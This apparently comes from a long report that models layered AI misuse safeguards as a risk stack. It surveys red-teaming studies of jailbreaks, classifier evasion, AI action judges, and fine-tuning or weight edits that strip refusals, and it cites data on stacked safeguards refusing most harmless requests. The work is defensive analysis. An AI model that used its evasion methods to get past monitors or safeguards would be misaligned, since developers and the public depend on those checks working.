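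Tantawy and colleagues took their attack probabilities from their own break-in tests and a public vulnerability database. They present these numbers as an illustration, since researchers don't agree on how to estimate them. Their more general result, which doesn't depend on these values, is that above a certain probability of a successful attack on the safety system, the plant can't meet its safety target no matter how reliable the hardware is.

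AI stacks have such links too, such as a vetted security researcher's hijacked account. Suppose that one novice in 100 in the invented stack gets hold of such an account. Its looser settings raise the miss probability to 0.9 for the refusals and 0.5 for the classifiers. This route adds 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0045 to the 0.005 that already gets through, nearly doubling the total. Someone who looked only at the three layers' ordinary miss probabilities would not see this increase.

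### Seven safeguards around one model

Security researchers routinely recommend stacking safeguards, but Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found no earlier work that measured whether two safeguards fail on different inputs. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak refusals, and attacked it with 100 harmful tasks from a public benchmark, running each attack three times from different random starting points.

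The main attack was a genetic search that placed sentences from a fixed pool of 30 before the harmful task, kept the combinations that brought the model closest to complying, and recombined them over 30 generations. The attacker knew which safeguard was in place and adapted to it. In a second attack, another language model read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompt.

| Safeguard | How it works | Attack success, genetic search | Attack success, rewriting model |
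|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Guard model | A separate model classifies the request and the answer | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Perturbation aggregator | Scrambles copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of replies | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that the target finds improbable | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Middle-layer probe | Looks for signs of harm in the target's internal activations | 0.73 | 0.21 |
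| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks text with unusual tokens | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Early-layer probe | Does the same as the other probe, nearer the input | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds a standing instruction that encourages refusal | 0.75 | 0.07 |

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three easily confused questions: whether two safeguards fail on the same *tasks* when the attacker can write a new prompt for each safeguard, whether they fail on the same *prompt*, and how often an attack on the *assembled stack* succeeds. Only the second question is about the ρ in the formula. A developer needs the answer to the third to know what attackers can achieve.

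The correlations between pairs of safeguards were at most slightly higher than the average correlation between repeated attacks on the model with no safeguard. Leaving out the guard model, the correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. In an unusual control, the experiment ran the same search against the bare model repeatedly. Any two of these runs tended to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that average by more than 0.026, which is less than the 0.094 range across the three control estimates.

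The safeguards appeared to share weaknesses mostly because some tasks are easier to get out of Vicuna than others. The average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171 after adjusting for how easily each task succeeded against the model without safeguards. This adjustment is useful to a developer choosing between safeguards, since a high correlation may have nothing to do with how the safeguards work. But if two layers both fail on the easy tasks, multiplying their miss rates still underestimates how often both miss, whatever caused the correlation.

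For the second question, every safeguard was tested on the same 800 prompts. The guard model blocked 786 of them. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, so an attacker facing only those two was in effect using the unprotected model. Their correlation was exactly 1 because both failed on every prompt, which is not evidence that they share a particular flaw.

A layer that blocks many attacks may still add little protection. On Llama-2-7b-chat, a model of the same size that refuses far more readily, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 shared prompts, or about two thirds. The results with the probe still had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the bare model, because nearly everything the probe blocked would have failed anyway. Counting blocked requests would therefore overstate how many attacks the probe stopped.

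The third question is the closest to degradation. The full stack of seven safeguards let through seven of 300 attacks on Vicuna, or about 2%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed removed the guard model, the figure rose to 57%, about 25 times as much. Because the lower figure rests on only seven successes, a multiplier of 15 or 50 would also be plausible. On its own, the guard model had cut attack success from 74% to 3%, also by a factor of about 25. Removing it therefore undid roughly all of its benefit, and the six remaining safeguards provided very little reserve.

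Multiplying the six separate rates in the table gives 0.14, far below the measured 0.57, because each rate already includes Vicuna's own resistance and the multiplication counts it six times. To count it only once, we can start with the bare model's 0.74 and multiply by the proportion by which each safeguard changed that rate. This gives 0.64, which is much closer but slightly too pessimistic. Published attack success rates nearly always include the target model's resistance, so multiplying them makes a stack look much stronger than it is.

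Alotaibi and Ahmed made their own estimate by counting the tasks on which all six safeguards had failed when attacked separately. This gave 0.47, ten percentage points below the measured 0.57. They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but luck in the searches could explain much of it, because a task counts only if six separate searches all succeed. By the correlation formula, two searches against the bare model would both succeed on 0.67 of tasks, although each succeeds on 0.74. That difference of 0.07 arises without any safeguards and is about as large as the gaps they found for pairs of safeguards. Whatever the cause, their advice to attack the assembled stack seems right, since the estimate from separate attacks was too low wherever the data could show a difference.

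The results also depend on the attack. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that contained a string of optimised gibberish but none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of the plain harmful requests, 22% of those with gibberish and none of the fluent ones. The guard model blocked 98% of the plain requests and 98% of those with gibberish.

But the guard model did much worse against the rewriting model. With the guard in place, the rewriting model's attack success was 19%, compared with 3% for the genetic search, even though it tried a median of only 24 prompts per task and the genetic search tried 720. The genetic search produces prompts that look like jailbreaks, while the rewriting model rephrased the request so that the guard classified it as harmless. Without the guard, the rewriting model's attacks succeeded only 22% of the time, so the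 guard gave little protection against them. In a risk model, a change of attack can therefore have the same effect on the numbers as the loss of a layer.

The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 8 for the bare model and 26 for the guard model alone. At least one safeguard had refused 60 of those 83 when tested separately, but none had refused the other 23. On a second set of harmless requests, designed to reveal excessive caution, the stack refused 398 of 400. The guard model alone let through 3% of the attacks, hardly more than the full stack's 2%, and refused far fewer of the first 100 harmless requests.

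Stronger models may behave differently, and the method becomes less informative as models improve. The attack on bare Llama-2 succeeded only 15% of the time, and the three control correlations were 0.50, 0.24 and 0.17, too scattered to serve as a baseline. The full stack blocked all 300 attacks, but it also refused every harmless request. Without the guard model, 6.3% of attacks got through, compared with the 1.3% estimated from the separate tests. Both targets are small and several years old, and every attack was a single message. For these reasons, 0.57 is a poor guide to how much protection a current commercial stack would lose without its best classifier.

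### Rules and AI judges

Yang studied newer models in a different setting. An AI agent with access to tools can delete a database or publish a password in one step, so developers often add a gate that checks each action before it runs. The study tested five gates on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One gate was a set of 174 text-matching rules. The other four were AI judges, language models that read the proposed action and decide whether to block it. Three were Claude models from Anthropic and one was GPT-5.5 from OpenAI.

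The rules missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.4% of the actions, close to the 1.3% that both did miss. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independence would mean that both missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%.

By these figures, switching off the rules would raise the share of missed actions about eightfold, from 1.3% to 10.5%. Switching off one of the two judges would only double it, from 5.2% to 10.5%. Multiplying the judges' individual miss rates would have predicted a nine- or tenfold rise. A developer with two judges loses less protection when one fails, but only because the pair provided less to begin with.

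To express this in one number, Yang asks how many independent layers would give the same joint miss:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss probabilities. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of a layer. Two independent layers score 2, while two that always fail together score 1 if they are equally good and somewhat more if they are not.

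A judge could also send an action to a human for review. Under strict scoring, which counts this as a miss because the judge didn't stop the action, the results were as follows:

| Stack | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Three judges from one company | 1.46 |
| Four judges | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rules and four judges | 2.77 |

The last row is very uncertain because all five layers missed the same action in only two cases. For some judges, the miss rate depends heavily on whether a request for review counts as a catch. GPT-5.5 asked for review on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, and its miss rate is 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. The second figure applies when a developer has nobody to do the reviews.

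Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang tested a fifth judge, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions. Pairing it with each of the other judges gave stacks worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, within the range for judges in general.

A layer's own score also poorly predicted what it added to a stack. An extra pack of rules for cloud systems reduced the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1%, but when combined with any three of the judges, the improved rules caught nothing more than the old ones because the judges already caught those actions. Removing the cloud pack would therefore increase the rule layer's own misses by a quarter without making those stacks less safe. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself but still caught a few that the judges missed.

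The study includes an accidental case of degradation. Anthropic's newer Sonnet model missed 95 of the 560 actions, counting reviews as caught, while an older version missed 21. Yang attributes most of the difference to the version, although some test conditions also changed. The number of actions missed by both Sonnet and the rules rose from one or two to ten. If the two layers' miss rates multiply, that number should rise 4.5 times, which is compatible with such small counts.

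For another judge, 50 of 112 batches came back from a different model version than the one requested, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field in the log. A developer that rents a judge might not notice if the provider replaces the model serving as that layer.

The rules and the judges looked independent, but Yang did not establish that they were. None of the four rule-judge pairs passed a test for independence that the study had set in advance, and the data were too few to exclude a moderate link. On another research team's set of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the rule-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. The correlation between judges also has no settled explanation. The difficulty of the actions accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the method.

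### Independence when someone is attacking

The correlations between Yang's judges, mostly 0.3 to 0.6, look similar to the 0.30 to 0.75 that an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper reported for jailbreak safeguards. Yang takes this as a sign of agreement, but it is weak support because Yang's judges all saw the same actions, while the jailbreak safeguards each faced different prompts.

A more important difference is that nobody was attacking Yang's gates. The dangerous actions were fixed examples, and the finding that rules and judges fail separately applies to those examples. Yang acknowledges that someone familiar with the rules could word a dangerous action to get past all of them. The joint miss rate would then equal the judge's own miss rate. This can happen without any correlation between the layers' failures, so two layers that fail independently on ordinary requests can still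 protect no better than one against someone who has studied the weaker layer.

Alotaibi and Ahmed saw this happen to their simplest safeguards. The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly statistic should complement a guard model because they work very differently from one. But neither blocked any of the fluent prompts that the genetic search wrote for it. The evidence that different kinds of layers fail separately therefore comes from the experiment without an attacker, and the experiment with one suggests that an attacker can remove the benefit of combining them.

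The novice in the invented example uses only jailbreaks that are already public, so for him the truth probably lies between the two. He doesn't search for gaps himself, but the people who wrote those jailbreaks did, perhaps against the same stack. A developer could start from correlations measured on a fixed set of public jailbreaks and remeasure them whenever a new jailbreak spreads.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* argues that, because safeguards can fail together, researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions from the others over one that fails less often. The paper compares seven ways of making AI systems safe with seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities. Three of the cheapest methods, including training on human feedback, are vulnerable to almost all the same conditions because they depend on the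 same way of building a model. The paper is about AI systems that cause harm of their own accord, relies on argument instead of measurements, and describes itself as exploratory. But its advice is sensible for misuse safeguards too, and the crude blocklist in Yang's study is a small example in its favour.

A developer following this advice could even choose a layer that misses more requests on its own. In the invented example, refusals miss 20% of requests and classifiers miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, so both miss 3.6% of requests. If the developer replaces the classifiers with a filter that misses 15% but fails independently of the refusals, both layers miss only 3%. The filter is therefore the better choice, although it misses three times as many requests as the classifiers when tested alone. It stops being better if attackers learn to get past it more than 18%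 of the time.

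## Classifiers weakened by new jailbreak methods

A classifier can become less effective without anyone changing it. Its miss probability is an average over a set of attacks, usually the ones testers had when they measured it. The probability can differ between attacks, as with Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model, which did far worse against one attack than the other. If someone invents a method outside the tested set, the old figure is still correct for the old attacks, but real attackers no longer have to use them.

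New jailbreak methods weakened Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The first version, from 2025, had an input classifier for the user's request and an output classifier for the model's answer. Anthropic trained both on artificial conversations based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what the model may help with. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that later got past this pair. One scattered the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text. The other made the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who hadn't read the question. The output classifier received only the answer, so it couldn't detect some of these disguises.

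### Three ways to represent a new method

The simplest way to include a new jailbreak method in a risk model is to raise the classifiers' miss probability for every attacker, as in the earlier examples, where it rose from 0.05 to 0.5. This is right if the method is public and so easy that every attacker uses it, but it badly overstates the effect of a method that only a few people know.

An analyst can instead record the evasion cost, which is the time an attacker must spend getting past safeguards to have a given number of requests answered. With a universal jailbreak, most of this time goes into finding the method:

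evasion cost = time to find a method + number of requests × time per request

In a hypothetical case where finding a jailbreak method takes 40 hours and each request takes six minutes, getting 50 answers takes 45 hours. Once somebody publishes the method, the next person needs only five hours. The time needed to evade a classifier is a useful measure for patient attackers, who would eventually get through anyway. But to turn it into a probability, the analyst has to assume how long attackers keep trying.

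The remaining option is a mixture, which separates the attackers who have the method from those who don't. If a share *h* of them have it, and the classifiers miss *q₁* of their requests and *q₀* of everyone else's, then

average miss probability = h·q₁ + (1 − h)·q₀

Suppose 10% of the novices in the invented example have a jailbreak method that makes the classifiers miss 90% of their attempts, while the classifiers still miss 5% of everyone else's. The average miss probability is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135, and two thirds of it comes from the 10% who have the method. If the method affects only the classifiers, the stack lets through 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.135 = 0.0135, or 1.35%, of attempts, which is 2.7 times as many as before.

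For a single request, this mixture gives the same result as raising everyone's miss probability to 0.135. The two cases differ greatly if an attacker needs several answers, as OpenAI expects for biological weapons. The table shows the probability of getting every answer past the classifiers, with one independent try per answer.

| Answers needed (invented example) | Everyone at 0.135 | 10% at 0.9, the rest at 0.05 |
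|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.073 |
| 10 | 0.000000002 | 0.035 |

In the mixture, 3.5% of novices get ten answers, and virtually all of them have the jailbreak method. An analyst who used only the average would conclude that practically nobody gets ten.

The average miss rate also depends on what share of the requests each group sends. If the 10% who have the method send half of all harmful requests, the classifiers miss 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475 of the total, not 0.135.

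The mixture is usually the best choice, because *q₁* and *h* change for different reasons and need different evidence. Testers can measure *q₁* by running the method against the classifiers, but the developer has to estimate *h* from what circulates on forums and what its monitors detect. Each additional 1% of novices who get the method adds 0.0085 to the average, so the average reaches 0.5, as in the earlier examples, when slightly more than half of them have it.

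### How the newer Constitutional Classifiers work

To stop the disguised answers, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the question as the model writes. It used 50% more compute than the old pair, so they looked for a method that needed less compute to do most of the checking.

Cunningham and colleagues settled on an activation probe. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. In training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger a block. They also gave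 the most weight to the passages with the highest scores, since a harmful conversation may start harmlessly.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which Anthropic built from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides whether to block based on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% probe and 45% classifier. The combination works well partly because the probe's and the larger classifier's scores on jailbreak attempts are less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers.

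Although the system has two stages, they are not two layers in series. If the probe fails to send a harmful exchange on, the larger classifier never checks it. Let *m₁* be the probability of this failure, and *m₂* the probability that the combined score is too low to block an exchange that the probe did send on. Then

miss probability = m₁ + (1 − m₁)·m₂

With invented values of 0.02 and 0.03, the system misses about 4.9% of harmful exchanges. If a new method raises *m₁* to 0.5, the system misses 51.5%, and no improvement to the larger classifier can bring that below 50%. If both stages checked every exchange, either could block it, and they failed independently, the same weakening would raise the miss rate to only 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015, or 1.5%. An analyst should therefore model the two stages as one layer, with a miss rate at least as high as the probe's.

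### What the red-teaming measured

Anthropic tested four versions by paying outsiders to break them, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Each participant had to find a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded the answers against a list of details taken from an unprotected model's answers. An attack succeeded on a question if its answer scored at least half as well as the unprotected model's. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

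| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Running cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

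The final system takes about a twenty-ninth as much compute to run as the 2025 design, and about a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, which is the comparison that Cunningham and colleagues emphasise. Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% of real traffic with the rebuilt version of the original system to about 0.05%. The drop looks larger against the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for the original system in 2025, which is nearly eight times the new figure. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals is lower still.

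It is less certain that the final system is harder to break. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a more than 10% chance of producing one or none. Anthropic also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards between tests. The zeros in the table apply only to participants in the bounty programme. Expert red-teamers outside it found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a larger classifier, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

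None of these results is a miss probability. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is the rate at which testers discover new methods, not how often a method works once someone has it. An attack that succeeds on six of eight questions works about 75% of the time, while the best probe by itself missed only about 1.4% on roughly 7,000 exchanges saved from earlier red-teaming. In the mixture, the saved exchanges give an estimate of *q₀* and the successful attack gives an estimate of *q₁*. The discovery rate indicates how often new methods will appear, but *h* is still unknown.

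### Attacks aimed at the stack

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a stack of safeguards that blocked the best ordinary attack on every one of a set of clearly harmful requests, but an attack designed for the stack succeeded on 71% of them. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first fully automated attack to find universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. Human red-teamers had found only one universal jailbreak against an earlier version in about 3,700 hours of testing.

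Tests using attacks not aimed at the stack therefore cannot establish a layer's miss probability. If an analyst used the 0% from the first experiment as that probability, the product of the layers' miss probabilities would be zero, however much another layer weakened. At best, the 0% is an estimate of *q₀*. If one attacker in ten used the attack aimed at the stack, about 7% of attempts would get through, and the ordinary test would not detect this.

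The same limit applies to much broader tests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 put together by experts. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Of the random jailbreaks, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so finding one cost an attacker about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. None of the 1,500 was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

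Because none of the 1,000 random draws succeeded, probably fewer than 0.4% of the possible combinations would work against those two models. This estimate doesn't cover attacks that adjust to the target's responses, which Timm and colleagues left out. The test is much better at exposing weak safeguards than at confirming strong ones, and Timm and colleagues say that passing it does not guarantee security. The results also show why each field needs its own miss probability. Ten of the experts' jailbreaks were universal for biology against Grok 4.3 and none were against Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better, or did worse, in the other four fields.

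For Astra, OpenAI retests all the jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds and runs new red-teaming. The retests can show that the model still resists known methods, but only the new red-teaming can find methods that have appeared since.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, measures how hard safeguards are to evade by timing its own experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known weakness needed 10 minutes to get the first system to reliably answer requests about biological misuse. The second required a new universal jailbreak and over seven hours, about 40 times as much effort. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

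Those seven hours apply to one of the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He says the latest models from some companies take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and those from others about five hours. UK AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much effort a company puts into its safeguards, and found almost no relation between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

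More recently, UK AISI's team took about six hours in 2026 to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The security vendor Penligent, citing the model's system card, reports that UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones reported to it. These results concern hacking, so they don't continue the earlier series from 10 minutes to seven hours, which covered a different subject. They do suggest that a few hours of expert work was still enough to find a jailbreak in 2026.

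Making a jailbreak take forty times as long can cut successful attacks by much more or much less than forty-fold, depending on how long attackers persist. In a hypothetical example, half of the remaining attackers give up every five hours. If a jailbreak takes 10 minutes with weaker safeguards and seven hours with stronger ones, 98% of attackers would persist long enough in the first case and 38% in the second, so the stronger safeguards cut successes by a factor of only 2.6. UK AISI expects novices to take far longer than experts. If they need ten times as long, the share who persist long enough falls from 79% to 0.006%, a reduction of about 13,000-fold. However, novices no longer need that time once someone publishes a working jailbreak.

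### Weak layers against a capable attacker

Adding more weak layers may seem pointless if experts can break every system within hours. A capable attacker looks for the gap in each layer, and if he beats each one 95% of the time, he gets through ten independent layers about 60% of the time. A single layer that he beats half the time would stop him more often. Extra layers also add code that can have bugs, and Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the systems around a classifier can work as jailbreaks.

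A weak layer can still slow down an attacker who will eventually beat it. How much it slows him depends on what he learns from each failed attempt. A lock with two dials of 100 positions takes at most 200 tries if each dial clicks when it is right, but up to 10,000 if the only sign of success is that the lock opens. A developer can therefore make weak layers take longer to beat by not revealing which of them blocked a request.

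Each failed try also gives the developer a chance to detect the attacker. If the developer notices 1% of tries, an invented figure, it has an 87% chance of noticing him within 200 tries. Davies and colleagues point out that their attack set off many flags while it searched, so they recommend monitoring across many requests as well as checking each one. They ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans, which an ordinary attacker wouldn't have.

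These replies are convincing for attackers who have to find their own jailbreak, but much weaker for someone who uses a finished one, because another person has already done the searching and risked detection. The novice in the invented example uses only public jailbreaks, so the extra layers protect against him mainly by delaying when a working method becomes public. UK AISI similarly argues that strong safeguards can give society time to prepare before dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available. Once a method is public, the benefit depends on how quickly the developer can block it.

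## Refusal training weakened by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can remove a model's refusals, whereas a jailbreak gets past them without changing the model. An attacker may do this on purpose, but refusals can also weaken by accident when a company fine-tunes a model for an ordinary job.

### What refusal training changes

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Refusal training comes later and leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, describes the idea that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities the model still has.

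Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training can be shallow. They compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B, a small open model, with the base version, which had no safety training. On harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed mostly in the first few tokens. The base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had already learned from pretraining that text opening with an apology seldom goes on to give instructions for a bomb, so refusal training only had to teach it the opening.

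Refusal training mainly changes how a response opens because nothing in it rewards the model for stopping partway through a harmful answer. The example refusals people write don't begin with half a harmful answer and then stop. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely begins a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one.

When refusal training changes only a few tokens of a model's answers, fine-tuning can also easily reverse it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four training steps and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens again changed the most.

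That model is old, but *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) says that most current safety training methods still rely too heavily on the start of the answer. Qi and colleagues found that teaching a model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening made it more robust to several kinds of jailbreak. But *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes a later fine-tuning attack that gets past defences that protect only the first tokens. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers another explanation, in which fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the model's output side that routes harmful requests to a refusal. Under both explanations, the dangerous knowledge stays in the model.

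### The same loss in three settings

The effect of losing the refusals depends on who runs the model afterwards and which other layers remain. The table applies the product formula to the invented stack.

| Situation (invented example) | Access controls | Refusals | Classifiers | Total | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stack | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 1 |
| A customer's harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2 |
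| An attacker uses the provider's fine-tuning service | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.024 | 4.75 |
| The developer releases the weights, refusals intact | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 40 |
| Someone removes the refusals from released weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 200 |

### Fine-tuning through the provider

Several developers let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the provider's servers. An attacker who removes the refusals this way still needs an account, and the provider can still run classifiers on everything the model writes. In the hypothetical stack, removing the refusals lets 4.75 times as many of the attacker's attempts get through.

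That multiplier assumes that the layers fail independently. If the correlation between the refusals' and classifiers' misses is 0.3, the original stack already lets through 18 attempts in 1,000. Weakening the refusals can raise that to at most 25, because half the novices have no account and the classifiers miss only 5% of requests. The risk therefore rises by at most about 40%.

Also, only the customer who made the fine-tuned model can use it, and everyone else gets the ordinary one. If one novice in 20 fine-tunes a model, the average for all novices rises only from 0.005 to 0.0059.

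Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, tested how completely customers could remove a model's refusals through fine-tuning services. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and several other models, then graded the answers to 60 harmful prompts with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as useful as possible). With their best method, the models consistently scored close to 1. A fine-tuning job cost $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. OpenAI's service and the Amazon service that offered Claude screened the training data, but the attack got past both screens. The researchers also retested the general knowledge of four OpenAI models. Three scored about the same as before, and GPT-4.1 mini scored lower.

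Murphy and colleagues conclude that releasing any model people can fine-tune also releases its "evil twin", equally capable and willing to do anything. This describes the model fairly, but it overstates how much protection is lost when classifiers also check the fine-tuned model. Still, a provider can't assume its classifiers will work. The harmful answers in these tests reached the researchers through the providers' own services, so any output checks that were running failed to stop them.

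Fine-tuning might also weaken the classifiers. *Safety Offset Learning* mentions an attack that hides harmful requests and answers in encoded training examples, each of which looks innocent. A model that has learned this encoding could produce answers that an output classifier doesn't recognise. If this raised the classifiers' miss probability to 0.5, the stack would let through 24% of attempts, 47.5 times the original figure.

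### Releasing the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own or rented computers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a developer must control the interface between user and model to check identities, restrict inputs and outputs, and oversee how people use the model. A developer that releases the weights gives up that control. It can publish its classifiers along with the model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls them trivial for a user to disable.

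The release thus defeats every provider-run layer at once. In the invented stack, it multiplies the total by 40 with the refusals intact, and removing them multiplies it by another five. Testing the refusals alone would miss most of the change. A provider can usually restore a weakened layer on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Researchers have repeatedly shown that refusal training, the remaining layer, can be removed. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with added defences. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Every model reached a StrongREJECT harmfulness score above 0.74. In smaller trials,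 two larger models were also vulnerable, with Qwen3-32B reaching 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93.

Without the limit on lost capability, the attack that made Qwen3-8B most compliant also cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model in that state answers almost anything, but its answers may be of little help. In a risk model, this raises the chance of getting an answer and lowers the chance that the answer works.

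An attacker may be able to remove refusals without training the model. Shi, Chen and Shen (2026), in *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, directly edited the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with 320 billion parameters. Refusals fell by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests, with no detected loss of capability. The conventional form of the edit, designed for simpler models, achieved less than a tenth of the full effect, so a new architecture can give some accidental protection until somebody adapts the method. Some refusals survived every version of the edit they tried, but these were mainly for violence, sexual content and hate, so they would do little to protect infrastructure such as a water plant.

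OpenAI attacked its own open model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing it in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that further training brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0% while maintaining its capabilities. They then trained it to be as good as possible at biology. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even this version did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

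In the risk model's terms, OpenAI accepted that *a*, the probability that an attacker gets the model's help, would be close to 1. It argued that this help would add little to the attacker's chance of success, partly because another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests. This is a sound way to justify a release, but developers have to redo the comparison for each stronger model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this comparison an assessment of "marginal risk" and warns that small increases can add up. If every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, a series of releases can raise the risk a lot even if each one looks harmless.

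### Harmless fine-tuning

A company could make a model less safe by fine-tuning it to tutor children in maths. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tested something similar by training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths problems. Both became substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples reduced their safety more.

The effect varies a lot between models. In *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions, caused no obvious drop in Llama 3's safety but a severe one in Qwen2.5's. Hossain and colleagues found an average StrongREJECT score of 0.35 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 after malicious attacks. But they again kept the most harmful of 40 settings, so 0.35 is closer to a bad outcome than a typical one. When Murphy and colleagues trained two small open models on harmless data, harmfulness stayed limited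 at every setting they tried.

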